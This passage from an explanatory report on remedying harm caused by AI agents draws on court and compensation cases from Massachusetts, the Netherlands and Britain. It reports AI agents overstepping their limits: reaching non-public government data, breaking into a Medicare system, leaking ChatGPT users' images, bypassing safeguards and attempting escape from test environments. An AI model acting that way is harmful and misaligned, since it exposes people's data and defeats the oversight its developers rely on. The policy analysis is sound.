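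This policy has probably sped up notices. OpenAI found on 29 September that agents had reached non-public bushfire data in New South Wales, and it told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI had taken weeks to report the earlier Medicare break-in.

OpenAI said in July that two of its own safety committees would consider the completed review. Outsiders also need to judge how much the search missed, which they could do by comparing it with a separate search. Suppose OpenAI finds 90 affected websites, outside researchers find 20, and 15 are on both lists. OpenAI's search then caught 15 of the researchers' 20, or 75%. If it caught the same share of all affected websites, the total is 90 ÷ 0.75 = 120. The two searches found 95 between them, so both missed the other 25. The true total is probably higher,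 because both searches will tend to find the most conspicuous cases.

### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September, according to the Axios report *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). The figure comes from unnamed sources. It covers behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards or escaping a closed test environment, and it includes failed attempts. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

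Many of the incidents arose in tests, some of which were designed to make the models misbehave. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not finish the task any other way. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many incidents. At 1.5%, a million such runs would contain 15,000 escape attempts.

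The sources don't separate incidents in tests from those in real use, so reviewers can't treat the total as a number of victims. It is still a fair measure of their workload. If 30,000 incidents each take two hours to assess, 50 reviewers each working on them 30 hours a week would need 40 weeks. Incidents that stayed inside a test environment have no outside victims, so reviewers should set those aside first and study them later to learn about the model.

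### The Massachusetts drug-laboratory cases

Courts in Massachusetts had to review a similar number of cases after misconduct by Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. She reported results for samples she had identified only by sight, forged colleagues' initials and sometimes added drugs to a sample to make it test positive. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. Prosecutors had relied on her work in more than 20,000 cases, and nobody could reliably tell which results were false.

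Closing the laboratory did not help the people already convicted. Normally, each defendant had to ask a court for a new trial, which required knowing about the problem, finding a lawyer and reopening a case that might be ten years old. Few did. Civil-liberties lawyers and public defenders asked the state's highest court to dismiss every case at once.

In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the court refused. It considered permanent dismissal a drastic remedy, and in some cases prosecutors could still prove the charge with other evidence. One judge, Geraldine Hines, dissented and would have dismissed all the cases. The majority ordered this procedure instead:

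1. Within 90 days, prosecutors had to list the cases they would not or could not try again, and ask the court to dismiss them permanently.
2. For each conviction they wanted to keep, they had to certify that they could prove the drug charge without Dookhan's work. They also had to send the defendant a clear notice, which the court would approve beforehand.
3. Defendants who could not afford a lawyer would get one if they wanted to challenge their convictions. If there weren't enough lawyers, the court could order a further remedy, including dismissal.

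Prosecutors had opposed a blanket dismissal, but once they had to justify keeping each conviction, they decided that almost none were worth the effort. In April 2017 they gave up more than 21,000 cases and kept a few hundred.

The court put the burden on prosecutors because the government had employed the chemist and so had to take reasonable steps to repair the damage. It also had practical reasons, since prosecutors had the files and knew what other evidence existed, while many defendants had moved, had little money or didn't know that Dookhan had tested their samples. The court found the letter that prosecutors had sent defendants in 2016 wholly inadequate.

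The burden also determines what happens to a case that nobody works on. If defendants have to apply, a wrongful conviction stands until someone challenges it. Under the court's procedure, prosecutors could no longer keep a conviction by doing nothing.

In 2018 the same court ordered the dismissal of whole groups of cases from a second laboratory, in Amherst, where the chemist Sonja Farak had taken drugs from the samples and standards. Government lawyers had also withheld evidence about how long her misconduct had lasted. Dismissal could not return the time people had spent in prison, but in 2022 the state agreed to pay $14 million to settle claims for fines and fees paid by defendants in cases from both laboratories.

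### The Dutch childcare-benefits recovery

The Dutch government tried to compensate the parents it had harmed quickly and examine their cases later. For years its tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay whole years of childcare benefit, often over small paperwork mistakes. From 2013 it also used a self-learning program to choose which applications to check, and foreign nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Families lost their savings and sometimes their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

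A few weeks earlier, the state had promised 30,000 euros to every wronged parent. Parents had to apply, and officials first checked briefly whether each applicant had probably been a victim. Those who passed received the fixed sum. A caseworker could then fully assess what had happened in each year. If the calculated compensation was more than 30,000 euros, the state paid the difference, and if it was less, the parent kept the whole payment. A separate committee considered claims for further losses, such as a lost business.

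The fixed payment helped many families long before a full assessment could have. Because it was so large, it also attracted people who had not been victims. Nearly 70,000 parents applied by the end of 2023, and the authorities recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

The full assessments were very slow because caseworkers had to reconstruct old decisions from incomplete files, and tens of thousands of parents were waiting. Some parents went to court over missed deadlines and won penalty payments, which raised the cost without shortening the queue. The National Ombudsman criticised the long waits and poor communication, and the Netherlands Court of Audit criticised the slow progress and rising costs. The government set aside about 500 million euros in 2020, but by 2022 the estimate was above 5 billion. The first budget was too small for a scheme of this size, since the fixed payments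 alone come to at least 1.2 billion euros for 40,000 parents.

A parent who had received 30,000 euros risked nothing by asking for more, so the second stage did little to reduce the number of full assessments. Britain later used a different rule for postmasters convicted on evidence from faulty accounting software. Parliament cancelled the convictions as a group in 2024, and each person could then either accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for a full assessment. This choice gives people with smaller losses a reason to accept the fixed sum. Claimants also had to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime, which is a simple way to discourage false claims.

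### Comparing the three kinds of remedy

Suppose a benefits office finds a flaw in an AI program that refused 10,000 applicants. The program wrongly refused 3,000 of them, who each lost 2,000 euros. The office has 40 reviewers, who together work 1,200 hours a week at 60 euros an hour.

A full review takes six hours, identifies 95% of the people who were wronged and mistakenly accepts 2% of those who were not. A quick test takes half an hour, identifies 90% of the wronged people and mistakenly accepts 10% of the others. After the quick test, 1,460 people ask for a full review, including half of the wronged people the test missed.

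| | Individual review | Blanket remedy | Quick test, then optional review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 50 weeks | About a week | About 11.5 weeks, with the quick tests done in just over 4 |
| Cost of reviewing | €3.6 million | Almost nothing | €0.8 million |
| Wronged people left out | 150 | None | About 160 |
| Others paid by mistake | 140 (€0.3 million) | 7,000 (€14 million) | About 710 (€1.4 million) |
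| Respect for the individual | Everyone gets an explanation, many after a long wait | Nobody learns whether their own refusal was wrong | Anyone who wants an explanation can ask for one |

The third option does best here only because few people ask for a full review. If all 10,000 asked for one, the office would need about 54 weeks, slightly longer than without the quick test. Something like this went wrong in the Netherlands.

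Individual review looks much worse if people have to apply for it. If only 40% of the wronged applicants ask for a review, the office leaves out 1,860 of them instead of 150. The office has the list of refusals, so it should open the cases itself, as the Massachusetts court made prosecutors do.

The size of the payment largely determines whether a blanket remedy is affordable. Let w be the share of people who were wronged, P the payment and c the cost of reviewing one case. Paying everyone wastes (1 − w) × P per person on average, so it is cheaper than a perfect review when

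(1 − w) × P < c

In the benefits example, w is 0.3 and c is 360 euros, so a blanket payment is cheaper only below about 514 euros. In the Dutch case, roughly 60% of applicants qualified, so paying every applicant 30,000 euros would have wasted about 12,000 euros per applicant, and probably more, because an automatic payment would have attracted more applications. The formula leaves out the harm caused by waiting. If people are losing their homes while they wait, a government should accept much more waste to pay them sooner.

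### Which remedy suits which kind of harm

For reversible AI decisions, such as a refused benefit or a suspended account, a quick remedy followed by optional review is usually best. The organisation can rerun every affected case through the corrected system, reverse any refusal that the system would no longer make, and have a person review the rest on request. It should be slower to reverse decisions that wrongly favoured someone. A family that received a benefit by mistake may have spent it, and the Dutch scandal began with demands for repayment. A rejected job applicant is harder to help, because someone else may have the job. The employer can at least offer an interview for the next vacancy, which takes so little effort that the employer could do this for every qualified applicant in the affected group.

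Leaked data cannot be taken back, so the first steps should cover everyone affected. The developer should ask the websites to delete the files, replace any exposed passwords and tell every person it can identify. Compensation needs individual review, because leaking a photograph of a rash has very different consequences from leaking one of a garden. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* adds that the agents posted the images on image-hosting sites and that the users had not opted out of having their data used for training. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not say whether the images identified real people. With only 53 images, someone could look at each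 one and contact every user who can be traced.

Each intrusion into another organisation's systems needs its own investigation. The developer knows what its agent sent and received, but only the organisation knows what the files contained and whether anyone else used the same weakness, so neither can finish the review alone. The developer should still notify every possible victim quickly, so that the organisation can change its passwords and save its logs before they expire. Even a failed attempt may be worth reporting, because the target can then check whether a better attempt would have worked. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attacks in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

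OpenAI says it lets each organisation decide whether and when to make an incident public. The policy expert Mackenzie Arnold objects that other incident-reporting systems don't work this way and allow a delay of at most 90 days. A developer could pressure an organisation to stay silent, or offer it something in return. An organisation may also prefer silence because the intrusion exposes its own poor security. If the files contained patients' records, the patients need to know even if the agency would rather not tell them, so the developer should also report such cases to a privacy regulator.
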